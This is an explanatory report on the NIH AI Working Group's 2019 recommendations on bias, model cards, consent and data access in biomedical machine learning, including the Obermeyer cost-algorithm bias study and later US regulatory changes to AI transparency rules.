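# The NIH AI Working Group's 2019 report on ethics, bias and consent in biomedical AI

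## What the working group was asked and what it recommended

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for biomedical research, runs its own laboratories and funds research at universities, hospitals and other institutions. Its budget was about $39.3 billion in fiscal year 2019, according to Tabak (2019), in *National Institutes of Health Update*. In December 2019 a working group made up mostly of outside scientists and engineers gave the agency eight recommendations on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples. Six dealt at least partly with ethics: bias in data, privacy, consent, and who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

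The working group could only advise. NIH's director takes outside advice from a standing panel, the Advisory Committee to the Director (ACD), which works through temporary groups of specialists such as this one. According to Francis Collins, the director at the time, in NIH's *Ensuring the integrity, longevity, and strength of the biomedical research enterprise* (2019), a working group develops options, the ACD turns them into high-level recommendations, and the director decides what NIH will do.

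NIH can decline such advice, as it did in a case from the same period recorded in the minutes of its *Council of Councils Meeting* (2020). Another ACD working group had reviewed NIH's grants for high-risk research and proposed three new initiatives. NIH's Office of Strategic Coordination declined two of them, one because it resembled existing programs and the other because clinical research may not suit grants that require no preliminary data. At the meeting, a member of that working group pointed out that nobody had told the members about the agency's response. The same office later became partly responsible for carrying out the AI recommendations.

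### Machine learning in one example

*Artificial Intelligence Working Group Update* (Glazer and Tabak, 2019), the slides with which the two co-chairs presented the final recommendations, includes a case study on fundoscopy, the examination of the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina, and eye doctors look for that damage in photographs. To build a program that does the same, researchers collect many retinal photographs, together with doctors' verdicts on whether each patient has disease serious enough to refer. The photographs and verdicts are the training data, and the verdict is the label, which the model learns to predict. Metadata are facts about the photographs, such as the patient's age and ethnic background, the clinic, the camera and the date.

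The slides showed the performance of one such model, published by Gulshan and colleagues in 2016, beside that of ophthalmologists on 8,788 images. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues predicted patients' age and blood pressure from retinal photographs. The co-chairs presented this result as an example of a model finding something surprising.

Without metadata, some mistakes are very hard to catch. Suppose one clinic sees mostly severe cases and uses an unusual camera. A model fitted to its photographs might learn to recognize the camera instead of the disease and still score well. Researchers call this kind of distortion a batch effect, and they can hardly correct for it if nobody recorded which camera took which picture. The group complained that many existing biomedical datasets lack this kind of information, including patient demographics.

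### The charge and the members

NIH held a workshop on AI in July 2018 and summarized it in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Advance Biomedical Research* (2019). Lawrence Tabak, the agency's principal deputy director, announced the working group at the ACD's December 2018 meeting. He cited exponential growth in biological data and the need for tools to handle it, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Tufts Washington Update* (2018), a newsletter for Tufts University.

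The charge of 14 December 2018 had four parts. Three were practical: to look for AI projects that would span NIH's institutes, to connect computer scientists with biomedical researchers, and to find ways of training people in both fields. The fourth was ethical. NIH asked the group to "identify the major ethical considerations" in biomedical research and in the use of AI for health research and care, and to suggest "ways that NIH can build these considerations into" its own work on AI.

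Tabak co-chaired the group with David Glazer, an engineering director at Verily, the life sciences company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The roster that Tabak showed in January 2019 had ten other names:

- from companies, Greg Corrado (Google), Daphne Koller (Insitro) and Michael McManus (Intel);
- from universities, Rediet Abebe (Cornell), Barbara Engelhardt (Princeton), Dina Katabi (MIT), Anshul Kundaje (Stanford), Jennifer Listgarten (Berkeley) and Serena Yeung (Harvard);
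- from the Broad Institute, a genomics research center, Eric Lander.

Most of the working group's members worked on machine learning, computational biology, or both. A thirteenth place, for an expert in AI ethics, was still open, and nobody on the list came from a hospital or a patient organization. The panel was lopsided, given that a quarter of its charge was about ethics. The group seems to have been aware of the problem, since it advised NIH to have a different and broader set of people write the ethical principles.

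### The interim report of June 2019

The members first met in February 2019 and reported to the ACD on 13 June. By then they had sorted their work into five themes: data ready for AI; "multilingual" researchers experienced in both computing and biomedicine; ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI); areas of medicine in which to apply AI; and areas in which to advance AI itself.

In the interim *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Update*, Glazer and Tabak (2019) treated ethics as urgent. They warned that inappropriate use of AI could do real harm, especially to under-represented and marginalized populations, and stressed above all that NIH could take the lead in building strong oversight and accountability. They said NIH should draft a charter for a "governance / advisory body on AI standards and ethics" in the second half of 2019.

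They also set themselves three questions for the autumn. The first was how NIH could set standards for labeling training data and models, much as prescription labels give patients the information they need before taking a drug. The others were how NIH could improve the ethical review of research that uses AI and how it could teach the research community about the social and legal risks.

### The eight recommendations

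The written report followed on 6 December 2019 and the presentation to the ACD on 13 December, according to *Creating trustworthy open data for scientific discovery* (Peng, 2024). The five themes had become three: data, people and ethics. The co-chairs listed three adjectives under ethics: "accountable", "informed" and "representative". They opened with the members' shared convictions that NIH needed new data, that the right data would attract the right people better than anything else, and that the time to invest in ethics was now, "before we dig a deeper hole".

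The recommendations run as follows on the December slides.

| No. | Recommendation | Ethical content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support flagship data generation: very large new datasets designed for machine learning | Stronger criteria for consent, privacy and accountability in the use of data |
| 2 | Publish criteria for datasets that suit machine learning | Clear provenance and full metadata, which help to expose distortions |
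| 3 | Design and apply datasheets and model cards, structured descriptions of datasets and models | A written account of blind spots, limits and possible harms |
| 4 | Publish standards for consent and data access | Consent rules that fit both medical research and machine learning |
| 5 | Publish ethical principles for machine learning in biomedicine | The whole recommendation |
| 6 | Develop curricula to attract and train experts in both fields | Some, in the content of courses |
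| 7 | Expand a pilot program for trainees and fellows | None stated |
| 8 | Convene collaborators from different disciplines | None stated |

The second recommendation has less ethical content than one might expect. In June the group had written that datasets must be deliberately built to be "useful, representative, and ethical", and in December it counted bias and poor representation among the faults of existing data. Yet its eight sample criteria for a good dataset cover matters such as sample size, measurements over time and ease of access. None requires the people in the data to resemble the people a model will serve, so a dataset could meet all eight and still leave out most of the population. The criteria were only examples, however, and the group did want demographic information in the datasheets of recommendation 3.

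Recommendations 6 to 8 are about people. The group wanted courses that teach biologists what machine learning can and cannot do, and that give computer scientists real biomedical problems to work on. The courses were also to cover the ethical risks of misapplying machine learning, such as hidden bias from training sets. The group also wanted social scientists and humanists to contribute, and policymakers to learn about the risks as well as the opportunities. The fellowship pilot had only five projects in the summer of 2019, and the group asked NIH to make machine learning a lasting focus of such programs. For the last recommendation, the group pointed to a workshop that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and suggested similar workshops at computing, biomedical and general scientific meetings.

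The group also named three things that it had discussed and was not recommending:

- NIH money for improving general-purpose machine learning techniques, because others would do that better;
- extra attention to the use of existing tools on existing data, because that would go on without help;
- investment in secure cloud computing for biomedical data, which the group called essential but not specific to machine learning, and already under way.

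The first two roughly match the two themes that had disappeared since June, on advancing and applying AI. In June the group had asked how NIH could support algorithms that are "interpretable and safe", meaning in part that a person can follow how they reach an answer. Safety came back in December under ethical principles, but none of the eight recommendations, as the slides word them, calls for interpretable models, an omission with some ethical weight.

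### Five areas where oversight lagged

The working group justified a separate recommendation on principles by arguing that researchers and hospitals were adopting machine learning tools faster than anyone was examining them. Glazer and Tabak listed five areas of unanswered questions, each of which reappeared as a likely heading in the principles that the group wanted NIH to commission.

1. Fairness and equity. Models should not reinforce existing biases or add to future differences in health between groups.
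2. Privacy and consent. The principles should match the consent standards of recommendation 4.
3. Reliability, safety and security. NIH should extend existing safeguards where they do not fit tools built with machine learning.
4. Accountability and governance. Here too the group preferred extending existing mechanisms to inventing new ones.
5. Education. Ethics should enter the new curricula, and NIH should inform a wider public.

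The group warned that without a coordinated effort, machine learning could reinforce medicine's existing blind spots and lend them an "unjustified veneer of technical credibility". This worry is reasonable, because a computer's score can pass for a measurement, while a doctor's prejudice can at least be challenged as one person's opinion.

The first two areas are also in tension. A model works for a group of patients only if data about them went into it, and collecting those data exposes them to the risks that privacy rules guard against. GovCIO Media's *NIH Makes Progress in AI Efforts for Research* (2020) reported that Glazer told the committee the new work had to include data on all populations, that all populations needed protection, and that the balance was hard to get right. The slides give no method for striking that balance, which the group left to the people who would write the standards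 and principles.

### From an advisory body to working groups

In its interim proposal in June, the group recommended a permanent body inside NIH. In December it instead asked NIH to assign standards for consent and data access to one working group and ethical principles to another. The second working group was to include experts in machine learning, biomedicine, law, public policy and the social study of science, as well as representatives of communities that the technology might harm. Its members would test their draft against new publications, look for gaps and revise it.

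This plan was more concrete than a charter and dealt better with who should take part. Checking principles against real papers is also a good idea, because it shows early on whether they would change anything. But an advisory body with a charter can keep reviewing projects as they come up, whereas a working group disbands once it has written its document. To follow up on both documents, the group proposed only "appropriate mechanisms" to ensure adherence, in nearly the same words each time, and did not say what those would be or who would run them. On their slides, the co-chairs gave no reason for the change. The group's firmest proposal for enforcement was in recommendation 3, under which NIH would eventually require datasheets and model cards for machine learning research, both in grant applications and in its own laboratories.

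### Acceptance

The ACD approved the recommendations unanimously. GovCIO Media reported that the discussion that day was largely about the workforce, and that Katabi argued that talented people care less about salary than about whether their work at NIH will have an impact. After the vote, Collins said that the agency would begin turning the advice into measurable actions and that the working group would keep meeting informally as needed.

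The director accepted the recommendations too, according to NIH's *Concept Clearance for Artificial Intelligence for BiomedicaL Excellence (AIBLE)* (2020), and two offices were assigned to implement them: the Office of Strategic Coordination, which runs programs that span the institutes, and the Office of Data Science Strategy. The Office of Strategic Coordination took on the flagship datasets, which later became the Bridge2AI program. In January 2020, Tabak (2020), in *NIH Update*, presented all eight recommendations to another NIH advisory council. The presentation worded the original charge slightly more firmly, asking how NIH "should" build ethics into its AI work rather than how it "can".

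## Bias in data and models, and the documents meant to reveal it

The working group mostly criticized biomedical data for leaving out people and information. Its one example of harm, however, involved an algorithm that a developer had trained to predict medical costs. Hospitals used those predictions as a measure of medical need when choosing patients for extra care.

### How data mislead

On their December 2019 slides, Glazer and Tabak listed a lack of representation among the faults of existing datasets. If the training data include few patients from some group, a model has few examples of how a disease looks in them and will probably make more mistakes about them. Nobody can check for such mistakes if the metadata leave out patients' backgrounds.

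Small samples cause problems even when they include every group. A model trained on few patients tends to learn chance patterns found only in those patients, which researchers call overfitting. Small samples also make test results less reliable. A group that makes up 5% of a 400-patient dataset has 20 members, so one or two more wrong diagnoses would raise its error rate by 5 or 10 percentage points.

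Data collected for another purpose can also mislead. The co-chairs gave the example of records of ordinary medical care, which are "often colored by the need for reimbursement". Bills record only what a hospital charged for, so someone who was ill but could not get an appointment looks healthy in billing data.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

The group's "cautionary tale" came from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published seven weeks before the co-chairs presented the recommendations. The paper examines software that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the software ranks the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million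 people in the US each year.

The researchers studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health and costs. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, was 6,079 self-described Black patients and 43,539 self-described White patients, all with insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and it asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

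The main question was whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. A score is calibrated if people who share it go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score, Y for the outcome, and B and W for Black and White patients, the condition is

E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W]

where E stands for the average. The result depended on the choice of Y. When Y was the next year's medical costs, the score came close to passing: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. When Y was illness, it failed badly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia.

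The gap arose from the algorithm's label, a patient's total medical costs, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments or leaving work, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. Even accurate cost predictions would therefore understate Black patients' needs. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the problem because past spending and treatment already reflected the difference.

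To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
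| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness rather than cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and the model became only somewhat worse at identifying expensive patients.

The study's best-known estimate is that without the bias, the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The calculation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

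Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random enrollment among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and enrolling those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

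### Why more data would not have helped

Two invented patients, Ruth and Carol, each have four chronic illnesses of the same severity. Ruth lives near a clinic, and her care cost $12,000 last year. Carol cannot easily take time off work, and her care cost $7,000. A model trained on costs predicts about the same amounts for next year. If an extra-care program admits everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, only Ruth gets in. A year later, the bills come to $12,000 and $7,000, so the model's predictions appear accurate.

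Suppose the developer worries that the training data contain too few people like Carol and adds 10,000 more, all with four illnesses and costs of about $7,000 a year. The model can then predict Carol's spending with more confidence, but it still leaves her out. If the developer instead trains it to predict the number of chronic illnesses, both women score four and neither has an advantage.

Even a count of diagnoses can make people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are, because their illnesses may go undiagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Still, counting diagnoses fits the program's purpose much better than adding up bills.

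### Criteria for datasets

Under recommendation 2, NIH would publish criteria for judging how useful a dataset is for machine learning. These would start as guidelines, and within two years a subset would become candidates for requirements. The slides offered eight examples:

- clear provenance, with as much metadata as possible;
- good description, including what each variable means and how its values vary;
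- accessibility, through flexible policies and a reasonable process;
- a sample large enough for both training and testing;
- several kinds of data on the same subject ("multimodal" data);
- outcomes as well as measurements, so that a model can learn what follows from what;
- measurements over time;
- active learning, in which analysis of the existing data guides the collection of new data.

A large insurer's claims data would meet many of the criteria on this list, since they cover many people over several years in standard codes. An algorithm trained on them could still have the same bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. They found it by linking claims to diagnoses and laboratory results, so the criterion most likely to have helped is the one calling for several kinds of data. However, the working group wanted such data for studying complex systems and did not connect them with bias.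 Clear provenance might also have helped if it had led someone to ask what billing records leave out.

### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet describes a training dataset, and a model card describes the model built from it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) had recently introduced the model card, with sample cards for two programs, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

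The working group suggested that a biomedical datasheet cover the demographics of the people in the data, including groups under-represented in biomedical research. The dataset criteria did not include demographics. The datasheet would also cover privacy, consent, copyright and any known blind spots that could create hidden biases. A model card would state the model's purpose, what training data the developers used, how they trained and validated the model, where it is known not to apply, and what harm its misuse could cause.

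NIH would first publish best practices for both documents. It would test these practices by writing datasheets for existing datasets, then apply them to new datasets and revise them based on the results. The requirement for grant applications and in-house projects would begin only after that. NIH would also encourage journals to ask for both documents when researchers submit papers.

Testing the forms before imposing them was sensible, but the grant application is an awkward place to require them. A researcher applying for money to build a model can only promise a model card, because the model does not exist yet. NIH would have to check again at the end of the project, which the slides do not mention.

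The two documents might look like this for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The entries follow the working group's headings and draw on the study, but only the developer could complete some of them.

| Document | Heading | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Demographics | Age and sex recorded. Developer to state the share of each racial and ethnic group. |
| Datasheet | Privacy, consent and copyright | Developer to complete. |
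| Datasheet | Known blind spots | The records are insurance claims. They show the care that patients received and omit care that they needed but did not get. |
| Model card | Training data | One year of claims per patient: diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Race excluded. |
| Model card | Training and validation | Trained to predict total medical costs in the following year. Predicts costs about equally well for Black and White patients. |
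| Model card | Known limitations | At the same score, Black patients are sicker: 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8 at the 97th percentile. |
| Model card | Intended use | Helping to choose patients for a program of extra care. |
| Model card | Potential harms | Patients who have received too little care in the past may miss out on the program. |

### What disclosure can and cannot do

The two most useful entries in that table, the blind spots of the data and the limitations of the model, both come from the study. Before October 2019, a conscientious developer might have left them blank or written that the model was accurate for both races, which was true of its cost predictions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias only after outsiders had pointed it out.

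A form that asks for "known blind spots" can reveal only those that the people filling it in already know about. *Introducing the Team Card* argues that bias in medical AI stems partly from the unexamined assumptions of researchers and developers, as well as from faulty data. It proposes another document, in which a team records its members' backgrounds and perspectives. That may prompt useful discussion, but a team can describe itself honestly and still not think to compare the label its model predicts with patients' health.

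A model card also doesn't change the model, so a hospital that reads about the bias but keeps using the scores will turn away the same patients.

Supporters of documentation can reply that a card is for its readers as much as its authors. A hospital analyst who learns that a tool predicts spending can ask whether spending is the right target, test the tool on local patients, and refuse to buy it. This is a good argument, but the history of the cost algorithm suggests that disclosing what a tool predicts is not always enough. Many experts knew what the scores measured, and health systems kept using them. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

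Buyers lacked test results showing how sick Black and White patients with the same score were. The working group's list for model cards does not explicitly include test results by group, although these were central to the 2018 proposal. Even results by group would not have revealed the problem if the developer had tested the model only against its own label, cost, because the algorithm looked fair by that measure. A useful card has to evaluate the model against the purpose people will use it for, which in this case means reporting illness by race at each score.

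### What NIH did next

Bridge2AI, the program that grew out of the recommendation on flagship datasets, has been developing criteria for AI-ready data. These go further than the eight examples in the 2019 report by covering ethical, legal and social implications and whether people can explain a model's results.

Outside NIH, the international project STANDING Together published recommendations in December 2024 that deal directly with representation. The project recommends that people who compile health datasets state which groups are included and which are missing, and that developers check how a model performs for groups at risk of harm.

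Requirements have been slower to arrive. The working group laid out a path from best practices to requirements in 2019, but more than four years later NIH was still at the start of it. From January 31 to February 2, 2024, NIH held a workshop on transparency in the reuse of data and models. One aim, according to NIH's *Toward an Ethical Framework for AI in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, was to "begin to develop transparency guidelines" for researchers with NIH awards. *Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the opportunities that the workshop's chairs and session leaders saw.

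NIH has since shortened its general rules for data. Researchers who apply for NIH funding for work that will generate scientific data must submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. NIH (2026), in *Updated Elements of an NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan*, introduced a simpler format for applications due on or after May 25, 2026. Most of it consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the researchers will share their data by the time of publication and protect participants' privacy. A short table lists the types of data and where they will be stored. No question covers which groups are missing from the data or how a model was trained, and applicants should include only the listed elements. NIH had evaluated more than 1,100 plans in the older format and found that many contained unnecessary details.

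Individual NIH programs can ask for more than this, but NIH does not appear to require datasheets or model cards for machine learning research in general. A common standard may come from elsewhere in the government. In September 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published an outline for one, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, though the standard would be voluntary.

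### A federal model card, briefly

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the same government department as NIH, did introduce something close to a compulsory model card for tools already in use in hospitals. ONC certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but according to National Law Review it reaches more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

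ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in late 2023, covered predictive tools in certified software, such as sepsis alerts. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) called the rule the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. From January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), users had to have access to 31 "source attributes" of each tool, including its developer, funding, training data, performance and known risks.

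The list was in some ways better than the working group's. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it covered the tool's output, its intended use, and whether it used data on patients' demographics or social circumstances. Such a form would show "predicts medical costs" close to "chooses patients who need more care", and a careful reader might notice the mismatch.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

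ONC retreated on much of the proposal. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 26, 2026 cuts 14 criteria. But it still eliminates the AI model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December 2026, except for a few that start on January 1, 2027.

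The agency's point about clinical utility deserves some weight, since a card can't protect anyone if nobody reads it. But the requirement had been in force for less than two years, so hospitals had little time to show whether they could use the cards.

Without it, hospitals will depend more on their own tests and on what developers choose to tell them. The civil rights organization NAACP has called for bias audits of medical AI in a 75-page document, described in The Herald's *US group presses for equity-first AI standards in medicine* (2025). That document is a warning and does not measure how biased current tools are. The figures from Obermeyer and colleagues can't show this either, because their patient data date from 2013 to 2015. Their method is still the best model for an audit, but it requires both a tool's scores and the same patients' health records, and outsiders rarely have access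 to both.

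## Privacy, consent and access to data

Anyone auditing a medical algorithm from outside needs patients' records, and patients have good reasons for not wanting strangers to read them. Arguments over such records often run three questions together:

- Did the person agree to this use?
- Can anyone work out who the person is?
- Who may obtain the data, and on what terms?

Consent concerns whether people agreed to the use of their data, de-identification (removing names and other identifying details) concerns whether the data can be traced to them, and access control concerns who can use it. Settling one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a volunteer may agree to publish her genome under her own name, and a hospital may remove the names from a million records without asking any of the patients.

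### Two sets of habits

Scientists who collect data directly from people usually need their informed consent under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human participants. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee of a university or hospital, oversees the study. But machine learning developers commonly build training sets by scraping, or copying public text, images and videos from the internet, without asking anyone. Glazer and Tabak gave this as an example of how the two fields' norms differ. They also listed "prohibitively restrictive access policies" among the faults of existing medical datasets, so the working group wanted both better protection and easier access.

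Medical researchers also use data without asking for consent, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. In *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) explain that the Common Rule exempts large amounts of clinical data. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health records, covers only identifiable data held by certain organizations and their contractors. A hospital that meets certain legal conditions can therefore often share de-identified records for research without the patients' knowledge.

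### Four gaps in the rules

The working group wanted clear guidelines on when researchers may reuse data and how they should inform participants. In January 2020, Tabak asked another NIH council how people could opt out, "at the beginning or later on". Opting out later is especially hard with machine learning, because deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

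A second gap concerned historically marginalized groups, such as sovereign American Indian and Alaska Native nations. Tribes are governments, and some assert control over data about their members. An individual member's consent doesn't resolve that claim. One member's DNA also reveals information about relatives and the wider community, who did not consent. NIH would have difficulty sharing control because, as Clayton and colleagues point out, only federal employees can by law govern repositories inside federal agencies. These include dbGaP, NIH's database linking genes to traits and diseases, so a tribe has no vote on who receives its members' data from it.

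The group also asked who counts as a "bona fide researcher". In practice, NIH limits access to large genomic datasets to qualified principal investigators backed by an institution, who must apply to an NIH Data Access Committee, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). This lets NIH hold the institution responsible, but it can exclude citizen scientists. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) told NIH that complex or costly procedures also put early-career researchers and poorer institutions at a disadvantage. NIH treats commercial and academic investigators alike, and it must approve any restriction of the data to non-profit use, even one written into participants' consent forms.

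The last gap was slow access to data. The group suggested a "data passport", which usually means vetting a researcher once and then accepting that approval for many datasets. This would save a lot of paperwork, but a passport establishes who the researcher is, and some participants care more about what the researcher intends to do with their data. In September 2025, NIH introduced common security and operating standards for its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025). These standards might make a passport easier to build, but NIH committees still review requests for genomic data.

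### What recommendation 4 asked for

Under recommendation 4, NIH would have a working group reconcile common machine learning practice, best practice in biomedical research, and international efforts to harmonize rules on consent and data use. NIH would then find ways to enforce the resulting standards. Elsewhere in their presentation, the co-chairs proposed building consent into every stage of a clinical study, involving patient groups in the design of data collection, and keeping audit records of "what data is used and where".

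"Reconciling" doesn't specify which side should change its practice, though one must, because a developer either asks people before using their data or doesn't. Susan Gregurick, who directed NIH's Office of Data Science Strategy, leaned toward the biomedical side in Bloomberg Law's *Google Has the Data, but Health AI Researchers Need Your Consent* (2020). She said that closing the gap meant making people aware that they were participants, explaining how researchers might reuse their data, and getting their agreement.

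### One patient's data

Frances, an invented patient, joins a diabetes study in 2016. She gives blood for DNA sequencing, has her retinas photographed, and signs a form allowing research on diabetes and its complications. Ten years later, a company wants the data to train a medical model that will answer questions about any disease.

Her consent does not cover that use. A broader form allowing any future health research probably would have, although nobody in 2016 could have described such a model to her. According to *Special Considerations for Genomics Research*, guidance from NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), an IRB may decide that researchers should contact participants again if the original consent for a genomic study looks too narrow. After ten years, some participants will have moved or died.

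Researchers may not need a person's consent for each study that uses their data. Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* describes two alternatives that are older than broad consent. An IRB can waive the consent requirement, or researchers can remove personal identifiers. Under HIPAA, they can do this by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

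De-identification often removes the legal duty to obtain consent, which is probably why people confuse de-identification with consent. Taking Frances's name off the file makes her harder to find, but it doesn't address any objection she may have to helping a company build a commercial product. Her DNA also stays distinctive, so someone with another sample of it might still recognize her.

Unlike de-identification, access control lets a committee turn the company down, limit it to diabetes research, or require it to work inside a secure computing system. But the committee's approval cannot replace the consent Frances never gave, and its control weakens once the company takes a trained model off-site.

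### Wide reuse against tighter consent

The working group wanted research to benefit all populations as well as protect them. Supporters of wide data reuse can argue that strict consent rules limit those benefits. If some groups consent less often than others, a dataset that includes only people who consented will underrepresent them. Clayton and colleagues add that consent alone does little to protect privacy. Many people favor sharing health data for research, including some who would be at risk if their data leaked.

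The people most exposed to harm may have the least reason to trust researchers. Clayton and colleagues mention fears about records of psychiatric illness, drug use, and reproductive and transgender care. NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains that federal certificates of confidentiality bar researchers, with a few exceptions, from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information to outsiders. But participants may not know about the certificates or trust them. Taking data from these people without asking could also put them off research altogether, which would make future datasets less representative.

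Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. Consent's weakness as a privacy safeguard is a strong reason to add other safeguards but a poor reason to drop consent, which also lets people refuse purposes they dislike. Asking for broad permission takes little effort when researchers meet participants in person. It is much harder for old hospital records, where tight access control and public notice seem a reasonable substitute, provided that somebody checks how the data are used.

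### What members of the public told NIH

NIH sought the public's views on these issues through another panel, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). The committee examined research that combines detailed personal data from many sources, such as medical records, fitness trackers and social media. It held community conversations across the country and deliberately included groups that biomedical research had historically marginalized.

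In the conversations described in NIH's *Data Science and Emerging Technology in Biomedical Research Report* (2023), participants' support for sharing data depended on who would receive it, whether they trusted the recipient, and whether their communities would get something back. Many wanted the consent process to tell them more about how and when researchers used their data, and some wanted more control. The conversations were not a representative survey, so they show the range of opinions better than how common each one was. NIH's equal treatment of companies and universities fits poorly with participants' concern about who receives the data. The committee suggested that payments or more control over personal data might increase support for research by for-profit firms.

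The committee's bluntest finding was that existing rules let researchers reuse data "without consent or adequate oversight", but its recommendations were milder. It asked NIH to align its policies with widely held public values and to develop best practices for informing communities about the reuse and linking of their data. Informing people is easier than asking for their consent, but it doesn't let them refuse.

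NIH has made the most progress on giving something back to research participants. In August 2026, its *Request for Information* (2026) proposed that clinical researchers share summary results with participants as standard practice. The request cites a NExTRAC report that came after the working group's. Comments closed on October 26.

### How four projects chose their rules

Bridge2AI, NIH's flagship data program, funded four projects that had to settle these questions in practice. All four must make their data broadly accessible to other investigators. Clayton and colleagues, several of whom work on the program, described the projects' choices in December 2025.

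| Project | Data | Consent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-READI | Surveys, eye images, and glucose and activity readings, for research on type 2 diabetes | Volunteers give informed consent | Registered users can download a watermarked copy for diabetes research; a committee reviews other uses and requests for sensitive variables |
| Voice | Voice recordings linked to health conditions | Volunteers give informed consent | Broad access for other investigators, as the program requires |
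| CHoRUS | Records of acute and critical illness from 14 health centers | None required: existing records, de-identified as far as practicable | Analysis only inside the project's cloud system; no downloads of the data |
| CM4AI | Measurements on human cell lines collected decades ago | None required: de-identified cell lines | Completely open, online |

AI-READI and CHoRUS show the clearest contrast in consent and access. AI-READI's volunteers agreed to take part, and approved outside users can copy their data. CHoRUS did not ask patients for consent, and it doesn't let users take records out of its system, partly to comply with HIPAA and state law. Getting consent would have been difficult because many patients in intensive care are unconscious, and including only those who could sign a form would leave out many of the sickest. Neither method captures the whole population, since volunteers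 select themselves and hospital records miss people who never got care.

AI-READI's rules also suit a case like Frances's. A team studying diabetes can download the data after registering, while a company building a general medical model has to apply to the committee and sign an agreement. This respects the reason volunteers joined the study while still allowing some other uses.

The program gathered public input through questionnaires, forums and focus groups, some of them with Indigenous groups and at tribal and historically Black colleges. Its criteria for AI-ready data, set out in *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, call for uses that match participants' consent and for data use agreements that computers can read. They also require a named governance chair, who certifies every release and supervises compliance with the CARE principles for Indigenous data. However, consulting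 people does not in itself let them decide, and Clayton and colleagues conclude that decisions have usually defaulted to the most powerful parties, including sponsors and investigators.

Enforcement remains the weak point. Repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and temporarily suspending access probably deters few people. Neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule lets people sue over a privacy breach, though some states have begun to allow such suits. The working group's idea of recording what data people use, and where, would help but would need funding.

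### When a model counts as data

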